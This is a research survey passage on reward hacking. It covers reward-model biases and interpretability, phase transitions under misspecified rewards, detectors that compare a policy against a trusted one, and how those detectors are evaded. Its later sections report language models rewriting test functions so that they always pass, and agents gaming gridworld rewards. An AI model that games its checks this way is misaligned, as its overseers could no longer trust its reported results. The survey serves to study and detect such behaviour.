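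The same paper uses the explanations to look for faults. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious behaviours, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, and more assertive wording. For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" became "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which adds no information. A language model helped decide which behaviours were suspicious, so here too, classifying something as a fault depends on an AI judge.

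They then added these behaviours to rejected responses and retrained the reward model to keep scoring the altered responses below the better ones. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training and about 2.5 points came from the explanations. For the Skywork model, the explanations added 0.4 points.

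### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short responses, a tester can score every possible response instead of starting from hypotheses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores gives each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling could miss.

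The reward models differed a great deal, even when they came from the same developer, and they tended to overrate common tokens. The most troubling results were the lowest scores. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and "wonder". It gave "blacks" −9.25, close to the −9.31 it gave "killers" and "massacres", a ranking that hardly anyone would call intended. Christian and colleagues found that several models scored references to identity groups very low, and suggested that training against harmful content may have caused this. Such words often appear in abusive text, so a reward model that learns to penalise the abuse may also learn to penalise the words.

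One-word answers are atypical of what a reward model has to score, but exhaustive search is impossible for answers much longer than that. The researchers used an optimisation method to find high- and low-scoring phrases of several tokens, and saw similar patterns. The results do not show how much mentioning an identity group would lower the score of an ordinary paragraph.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

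Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data but scored answers about the greatest thing ever differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of this difference.

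A word list from psychology separates agency (words about achieving individual goals, such as "success") from communion (words about relationships, such as "family"). Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models among the same ten reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

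The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before any training on instructions or preferences. Christian and colleagues expressed this difference as a reward. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so for any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ it is possible to work backwards to the reward that would turn one into the other:

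$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Rare tokens can produce huge ratios that make no practical difference, so the researchers weighted each logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. For turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

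To rule out other causes, they trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More data narrowed it further, and with about 100,000 comparisons it mostly closed, though not for models built on Qwen, a third family. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text.

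Preferring "Freedom" is not a fault in itself, since nobody can say it is the wrong answer. But if the people who supplied the comparisons would rank the two words in a definite order, at least one of these reward models ranks them wrongly, and the preference data cannot be the cause because both models were trained on the same data. Where the comparisons contain little about a subject, a reward model's ranking may come largely from its pretraining. A developer could check for this cheaply by training a second reward model on a different base and looking at where the two disagree.

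### Following the score through the network

Someone with access to a reward model's weights can try to trace how it computes a score. The last step is simple. The network turns the prompt and response into a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a typical model with 8 billion parameters), and a linear head takes a weighted sum:

$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

The hidden state is the sum of an initial representation of the last token and two vectors from each layer. One vector comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a feed-forward block. Applying the weights $w$ to each vector in the sum splits the score exactly into contributions from the initial representation and each block. Applying $w$ to the hidden state after a given layer gives the score the model would produce if it stopped there.

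*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for both calculations and applies them to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. In the Skywork model, the better response's lead over the worse one reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. The block-by-block split attributed most of the score to the last three feed-forward blocks. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every category.

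This apparent explanation failed when Nadaf tested it with activation patching, which involves replacing one block's output for the better response with that block's output for the worse response and measuring how much the score changes. If the blocks with the largest contributions were the most important, patching them should have changed the score most. But the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect, averaged over three pairs of responses, was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, patching the last feed-forward block, which contributed 5.6 points, had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30 points.

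Part of this disagreement is expected. Every later block depends on the first one, so changing it disrupts everything downstream, while other blocks can compensate for a change near the end. The experiment also used only one pair of responses per category, which is enough to show that a block's contribution does not reliably predict the effect of changing the block, but not how often the two disagree.

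Nadaf also looked for directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts such as agreement, formality and hedging. A direction's alignment with the head is the cosine of the angle between it and $w$. In the Skywork model, adding the agreement direction to the hidden state raised the score linearly, by about 1 point per unit. This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because for all six concepts the slope was between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment, and a linear head would produce a near-constant ratio like this for any direction if nothing later in the network altered it. Nadaf also tested the behaviour directly, by giving the same model sycophantic and ordinary versions of two responses. The sycophantic versions scored much lower, though two pairs prove little.

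### Sparse autoencoders

Even a correct account of which blocks matter would not tell a developer what the reward model rewards, because a block has no obvious meaning. Single numbers in the hidden state are not much easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to break the hidden state into parts that people can understand. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ of $d$ numbers as a much longer list $z$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

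$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_0)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_0.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset $b_0$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few entries may be active at once, each one tends to stand for a recurring pattern in the text, and researchers call these entries features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, so the linear head splits the score into feature contributions:

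$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The reward changes by $w \cdot d_i$ per unit of the feature. A tester could sort the features by this number and look for undesirable ones near the top. Nadaf's software supports this, but the paper lists the experiment as future work. Wang and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders before settling on their search, and found them less fruitful for discovering undesirable features that raise the reward.

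*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds interpretable features into the reward model itself. Its design, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers and attaches a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. A linear head then computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features, $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, so the reward splits exactly into contributions from each feature, with no reconstruction error. A model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. On RewardBench 2, the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6, against 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model, so the design did not reduce accuracy.

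GPT-4o described each feature after reading passages that activated it. A feature for harmful actions and advice had a negative weight, as it should, and one for calculations and programming had a positive weight. However, the descriptions need checking. Another feature with a positive weight was labeled "ethical considerations", but one of the passages that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite closing lines, rewarding it is much less desirable than rewarding ethics, and a reader couldn't tell this from the label.

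Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored RewardBench 2 again. Scores rose for the good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else, including the bad responses to the same prompts. The rise was expected, since a larger weight must raise the score wherever the feature is active, but the small change elsewhere shows that the feature picks out good safety responses fairly specifically. The test covered only one feature, which was chosen because it looked promising and concerns something that people want the model to reward. Nobody has yet shown that examining such features reveals a fault that simpler tests would miss.

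### Known biases that persist

A linear head also offers a cheap way to repair some biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average the final hidden states of responses with an attribute, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every hidden state before the head scores it:

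$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p, \qquad r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

If a bias lies mostly along one direction, this correction should remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for known biases and then applied the correction. Four were recent and strong, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

| Bias | Finding before correction | Effect of the linear correction |
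|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model overrated long correct answers; several newer models underrated them | Narrowed the gap |
| Uncertainty | All five gave wrong answers higher scores when stated without doubt | Reduced the bias in all five |
| Position | Scores depended on where an answer stood in a list | Reduced the bias in three models |
| Agreement with the user | A wrong answer often won if the user had suggested it | Also reduced agreement with correct suggestions |
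| Model style | Scores varied with how much a response resembled particular language models' writing | Classed as resistant |

For the length test, the researchers used school maths problems because a correct answer can be long or short. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of about 170 words and with a padded version of the correct one of about 480 words. A sound reward model should choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. The newer models chose it less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. These models would have passed a test that checked only whether padding was rewarded, a behaviour similar to one of the suspicious ones that He and colleagues found in RM-Mistral-7B.

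Expressions of doubt caused larger errors. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. After the correction, expressing doubt lowered an answer's score when the reward model could identify the right answer and raised the score when the model could not, which is roughly what people would want.

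Applying all the corrections together lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, accuracy rose modestly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The strength of a correction can also matter. In a related test, Fein and colleagues checked whether the confidence label that a reward model scored highest matched its actual accuracy. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

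Agreement with the user was harder to fix. The researchers tested each model only on questions it answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave it the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. The Skywork model that Wang and colleagues had searched did so in 31%. Removing the agreement direction lowered these rates, but it also made the models less likely to favor the right answer when the user had suggested it. This is hard to avoid when removing a single direction, because agreeing with the user is right when the user is right. A correction has to depend on both whether the answer agrees with the user and whether it is correct.

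The style bias is less familiar. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each response was under a given language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. A reward model may therefore score a policy's responses higher or lower partly because of the policy's model family. If a developer uses such a reward model to compare policies from two different families, some of the difference in scores may be unrelated to quality.

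## Sudden changes in behaviour and detectors that use a trusted policy

A developer who knows how a reward is misspecified still doesn't know which policies will exploit the error. On the simulated motorway, small policies merged and larger ones stopped on the slip road, although both had trained on the same reward. Pan and colleagues looked for such changes under nine misspecified rewards. They then tested whether they could detect bad policies by comparing them with one that people already trust.

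### Nine rewards and policies of many sizes

The experiments used four simulations. In traffic control, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars at a motorway merge or at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy sees test results each day and can raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing on a five-level scale. The other two are insulin dosing, where the policy makes a decision every five minutes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river.

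For each reward, Pan and colleagues trained separate policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows whether the true reward fell with network size, and whether it fell suddenly.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | yes | yes |
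| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | no | no |
| COVID | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

The sudden changes are phase transitions, in which a policy above a certain size switches to a different kind of behaviour. Its proxy reward jumps while its true reward drops.

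The researchers also varied three things other than size that can make a policy more capable. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists this weighting error as harmless. In the traffic simulation, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. More testing in the COVID simulation, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

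### Behaviour on either side of a transition

The COVID change is less obviously bad than the stopped cars on the slip road. The proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger policy tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, while intensive-care use was still low, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions down. Its true reward was lower because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection. Some public health officials would probably prefer the larger policy, so calling it misaligned depends on accepting the weight the true reward gives to political cost.

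In the insulin task, where the decline was not sudden, larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger policy's treatment still cost more overall.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, where the true reward was the game score, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies shot less but flew better, and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some policies, however, earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running.

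### Why correlations and trends gave no warning

Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true rewards, including in cases where hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues took one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another with the highest proxy reward, ran each 30 times, and correlated the two rewards across the rollouts. The correlation was lower for the trained checkpoint but still high. Only the motorway reward that used speed in place of journey time had a negative correlation.

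The correlation between proxy and true reward within one policy's rollouts reflects only the variation in that policy's behaviour. In an invented example, a merging policy has proxy rewards of 10, 11 and 12 in three rollouts and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. A stopping policy has proxy rewards of 14, 15 and 16 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 for each policy, but switching from merging to stopping raises the mean proxy reward by 4 and lowers the mean true reward by 4. The correlation over all six rollouts is −0.71, but it can't be calculated until a stopping policy exists.

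Extrapolating from smaller policies fails for the same reason. While every policy merges, larger networks may merge better, and both the proxy and true rewards can rise smoothly with size. Those results don't show what rewards a policy would get by stopping. Once a network is capable enough to find the stopping strategy, training favours it, and the true reward falls below the trend line. The jump in proxy reward is a clue, but it appears only when the behaviour changes, and a genuine improvement could cause a similar jump.

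The averaged gold curves in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments were much smoother, perhaps because a policy can go wrong on different prompts at different times. The transitions in the traffic and COVID simulations also occur between policies of different sizes, so they do not show that behaviour would change as suddenly within a single training run.

### The Polynomaly task

Since the trend gives no warning, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting bad policies directly. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, a detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted policy, and must decide whether the unknown one is acceptable without seeing its true reward. People have checked the trusted policy and found it acceptable, but it need not be the best available. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized, because these had reasonable true rewards and did not hack.

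The detectors work in four steps.

1. Run the unknown policy, five times in traffic or 32 times in the COVID simulation.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the COVID simulation, record the probabilities that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions, and those that the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
3. Calculate the distance between the two distributions.
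4. Use the mean of these distances, or their range (the largest minus the smallest), as the policy's anomaly score.

For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, the distance is either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or a squared form of the Hellinger distance:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M), \qquad H = \tfrac12\sum_a \big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2.$$

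Both are zero for identical distributions and, unlike the KL divergence, do not depend on the order of $P$ and $Q$. Suppose that on some day of the epidemic the trusted policy would raise restrictions with probability 0.1, keep them with probability 0.8 and lower them with probability 0.1. The unknown policy's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Expanding the square gives

$$H = 1 - \big(\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.7} + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.1}\big) = 1 - 0.765 = 0.235.$$

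The Jensen–Shannon divergence is similar, at 0.223, though its maximum is 0.69 and that of $H$ is 1.

Which policy looks more suspicious can depend on whether we use the mean or the range of its daily difference from the trusted policy. A policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.235 on 10 days out of 200, and is identical on the rest, has a mean of 0.012 and a range of 0.235. A policy that differs by 0.02 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero.

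### How well the detectors did

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on the five Polynomaly tasks.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merge, speed for journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
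| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task. On the COVID task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly worse than chance, while the range of Hellinger distances did well. This may be because the larger COVID policies differed strongly from the trusted one on only a few days, when they tightened restrictions early, and a mean dilutes such differences. A developer with a new task cannot tell which detector to use without labelled examples of bad policies.

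The collections are also very small. With seven problematic and three acceptable policies, the AUROC of 0.810 on the first task means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Random scores would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The COVID score of 0.881 is stronger evidence, since random scores would match or beat it only about 1% of the time, but it is the best of three attempts.

Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. They used whichever threshold gave the highest score, which makes the detectors look better than they are when problematic policies are common. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, but flagging all ten policies would have given the same score.

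One of the researchers compared the policies' true rewards with each other and labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which are the ones a developer would most need help with. A developer would also have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, which AUROC does not provide.

### When improvement looks suspicious

The basic objection to these detectors is that a much better policy will also behave differently from the trusted one. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a forum post about an exploratory experiment, illustrates this with a small language model that played the word-guessing game Wordle. The flawed proxy gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place. The detector used 2,000 logged games by a trusted policy to estimate how much a new policy differed from it. Its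 score is the effective sample size, the share of those games that still carry useful information about the new policy. A low score means the two policies play very differently.

The score was 0.00 for all three hacking policies tested and 0.64 for a harmless variant of the trusted policy. But a better player, which solved games more often and faster, scored 0.03 and raised a false alarm, since this was below the threshold of 0.05 set in advance. A policy that had become worse on both the proxy and the true measure scored 0.12 and raised no alarm.

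Another measure, how often a policy chose words that the trusted policy almost never used, did separate the groups. The rate was only 1% for the better player, compared with 15% to 16% for the hackers. But the experimenter noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and the hackers had learned by copying a scripted player, whose habits might explain the unusual words. The experimenter also compared one hacker with a harmless policy at a similar distance, and set a test in advance for whether a measure tracked hacking more than distance. None of six measures passed. Each policy was trained only once, so the results show that false alarms can occur but not how often.

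Penalising distance from the trusted policy during training has a related problem. Suppose the trusted policy has a proxy return of 10, an intended, better policy has a return of 14 at a distance of 2, and a hacking policy has a return of 30 at a distance of 4. If the training objective subtracts $\lambda$ times the distance, the better policy beats the trusted one only when $\lambda$ is below 2, and beats the hacking one only when $\lambda$ is above 8. No value of $\lambda$ makes the better policy score highest, even though the hacking policy is further from the trusted one.

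In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a suitable $\lambda$ in four small grid worlds, running each ten times. In one version of the test, such a value existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. In another, where policies mostly took their best action but sometimes acted at random, it existed in between 0% and 60% of runs, depending on the world and the distance measure. The distances here compared the situations the policies visited as well as their actions, so the problem is not limited to distances that compare only action probabilities.

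Their alternative evaluates the policy that a change produces instead of the size of the change. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains one copy of the policy with that experience and another without it. It then scores both copies with its current estimate of long-term reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Across the four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

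The method needs some data free of hacking to start with, and that data may account for much of its success. In five of the seven tasks, training on a reward model learned from the clean data and never updated did as well as training on the true reward. The method also cannot catch errors already in its starting estimate.

### When a harmful change alters few actions

A policy can also do great harm while hardly differing from the trusted one at any single step. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), an early version of *Correlated Proxies*, gives the example of a car on a cliff road. Suppose the trusted policy never swerves towards the edge and the unknown one has a 1% chance of doing so at each step. The squared Hellinger distance at each step is only 0.005, far below the 0.235 of the COVID example. Over 200 steps, however,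 the car has an 87% chance of going over the cliff under the unknown policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare where policies end up. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

A car at the bottom of a cliff spends its time in situations that the trusted policy never visits, so the two occupancy measures are far apart. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and returns are on the same scale, then for any reward whatever,

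$$|J(\pi_{\text{trusted}}) - J(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} |\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)|.$$

A small occupancy distance therefore guarantees that the policy is not much worse than the trusted one, even when nobody knows the true reward. A large distance doesn't show that the policy is worse, because it might be much better.

Large simulations have too many possible situations to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to tell the two policies' situations and actions apart, and used its scores to estimate the distance between the policies. They then divided each training run into ten segments and tested how well the distance identified segments that had a higher proxy reward than the trusted policy but a lower true reward.

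| Simulation | AUROC, occupancy distance | AUROC, action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering (a grid world) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The last three simulations come from Pan and colleagues, although for insulin the true reward is now health risk and the proxy is cost. Occupancy distance did better in every case. The scores do not show how much it would improve on the Polynomaly detectors, because the policies and labels differ. Even the action distance scored 0.98 in traffic here, well above the Polynomaly results. This may be partly because many runs penalised moving away from the trusted policy. Weak penalties allow both large distances and hacking, so the two naturally occur together.

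The choice between the distances matters less for a chatbot that answers a prompt with a single response. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the distances are equivalent in this case under the usual training set-up. The distances can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

### Policies trained against the detector

Pan and colleagues warn that if a developer penalises whatever a detector flags, the policy will optimise against the detector, which must be able to withstand this.

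In traffic experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising action distance during training made the policies' actions look more normal but did little to reduce the harm they caused. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty without using the true reward, by looking for the setting at which the distance dropped most sharply. The resulting policies had a median true reward of about −55,000, compared with −57,000 without the penalty and −2,300 for the trusted policy.

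Penalising the occupancy distance in the same way gave −1,250, better than the trusted policy. But for insulin the median was about −182,000, well below the trusted policy's −73,000, so penalising a better distance did not prevent hacking in every case.

The distance network in these experiments kept learning from the policy's new behaviour during training, which should make it harder to fool than a fixed detector. Beigi and colleagues go further and train their Auditor against a policy that tries to evade it. Neither approach guarantees that the detector will still work on a more capable policy.

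### What became of the benchmark

Later researchers have used the simulations more than the detection task. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, uses the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations to train policies that do well even under the worst plausible true reward. No one seems to have published results for a newer detector on Polynomaly's own 74 policies, so we don't know how much newer detectors improve on the original baselines.

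More recent work reports progress on other data. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines several detectors, each designed for a particular kind of hacking. Together they reached an F1 score of 80.0%, 10.4 to 14.7 percentage points higher than general anomaly detection methods. Removing the detector for the most common kind of hacking lowered the score to 75.8%. These results suggest that looking for specific kinds of hacking works better than looking for anything unusual, but specialised detectors may miss new kinds.

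Having something to compare against also helps when a language model is the detector. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments*, collected 517 coding rollouts covering 54 categories of exploit. Models found the hacks more reliably when they compared rollouts than when they judged each one alone.

### Language models with hidden objectives

All of these comparisons need a trusted policy. A smaller network could serve as one in the traffic simulation, but this may not work for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In some of the puzzles, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

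Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models from 2025 without training them on the puzzles. The models received the grid, their recent moves and the available moves, but no description of the goal or the reward. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. They describe GPT-5-mini's behaviour as reward hacking, but it was simply a bad strategy, since it earned less observed reward than completing laps (9.4 against 24.1) as well as a lower hidden score (12.7 against 48.4).

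The evidence from training is more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models of every size learned the back-and-forth loop. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22, nearly the same as Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned with its laps, but their hidden score was near 0, far below that model's. The models found the loop early and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

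In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalises it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Its hidden score before training was −62.5, so training on the flawed reward still greatly improved the model by the designers' own measure. The growing gap between observed reward and hidden score shows that the reward is misspecified, but unlike in the traffic simulation, the hidden score did not fall.

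Several changes to training failed to prevent these results, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, finer-grained credit for individual steps and a bonus for varied output. The smaller models learned the same loop as the larger ones, so a detector that used one of them as its trusted policy would not have flagged the loop as abnormal.

A good hidden score can also be misleading, because a model may earn it by misunderstanding the task. In another puzzle, the agent may be shut down when it crosses a certain tile, and the hidden score penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, the best of the four untrained models, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose. Someone who looked only at the score might have chosen it as a trusted policy.

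## Predicting and spotting reward hacking while language models are trained

A developer of a language model may have no trusted policy for comparison, but every training step produces new rollouts, and some of them may show reward hacking directly. The share that does often stays low for a while and then climbs quickly. The onset is the first training step at which it reaches a stated level. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write this as

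$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \ge \tau\},$$

where $H_t$ is the share of rollouts that hack at step $t$. They set $\tau$ to 0.5, while other researchers have used thresholds as low as 2%. If hacking makes up 1% of rollouts at step 10, 3% at step 20, 20% at step 30 and 60% at step 40, the onset is around step 20 by the low threshold and around step 40 by the high one. Onsets from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

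### How a rare exploit spreads

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which compares its reward $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

$$a = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

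Suppose a program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing its tests. In a group of 16, one program passes by cheating and the other 15 compile but fail. The cheating program then has an advantage of 3.9, and the others have −0.26. If eight of the 15 had passed honestly, the cheating program's advantage would have been only 0.88. If all 16 had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. Training therefore doesn't reinforce an exploit until the policy happens to produce it, and reinforces it most when honest success is rare.

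How soon the first reward hack appears depends on how many responses the policy generates. If one response in 1,000 cheats, a training step with 16 prompts and 16 responses per prompt has a 23% chance of including at least one cheat. With 64 responses per prompt, the chance is 64%. Each reinforced cheat makes further cheating more likely, and a trick learned on one prompt can carry over to others. This growth can look as sudden as the phase transitions in control tasks, but it happens within a single run.

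### Failed attempts, honest work, then successful hacking

Hacking can also fade before it takes over. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. The reward was the same as in the example above, but the models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests. No prompt suggested this. Both models went through the same three stages.

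1. For about the first ten steps, many responses replaced the test function. Most of these attempts failed, because the new function still contained real checks and the model's own program could not pass them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, now with functions that only printed a message and could never fail. Successful hacking then dominated the rest of training.

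The pattern appeared with five random seeds for both models. Wu and Tang suspected that it depended on how little reward the models could earn honestly in the second stage, and tested this in two ways. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never reached the third stage, though the weaker Llama model still did. They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. Successful hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. This second experiment is good evidence for their explanation because it changes the supply of honest reward without changing the problems. They also suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what a passing program looks like, but did not test this separately.

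A developer who counted only successful hacks would have missed the first stage, and one who counted attempts might have seen them fade by step 20 and concluded that the problem had gone away. Wu and Tang acknowledge that the setting was artificial, since removing the models' access to the test function would have been a simpler fix than anything done during training.

### Simulating a run before it starts

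Deng and colleagues try to predict the onset of reward hacking for a whole training recipe, meaning the initial policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt.

Most of the runs used 992 LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution but did not show the function, so the policy could write its own. A response counted as hacking if its test function passed a program that failed the real tests. It also counted if the program worked but the test function was rigged, for example to accept a placeholder that always returns 0. In a second set of runs, the policy saw some example tests, and a response counted as hacking if it passed all of them but none of the hidden tests.

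How often the initial policy hacked did not determine when the onset of hacking came. One policy hacked more than another before training but took much longer to reach the onset. A single initial policy also reached it at very different steps under different training recipes, and the step varied even between repeated runs of one recipe. Similarly, the check on the initial policy's rollouts can show that a failure is likely to grow, but not when it will.

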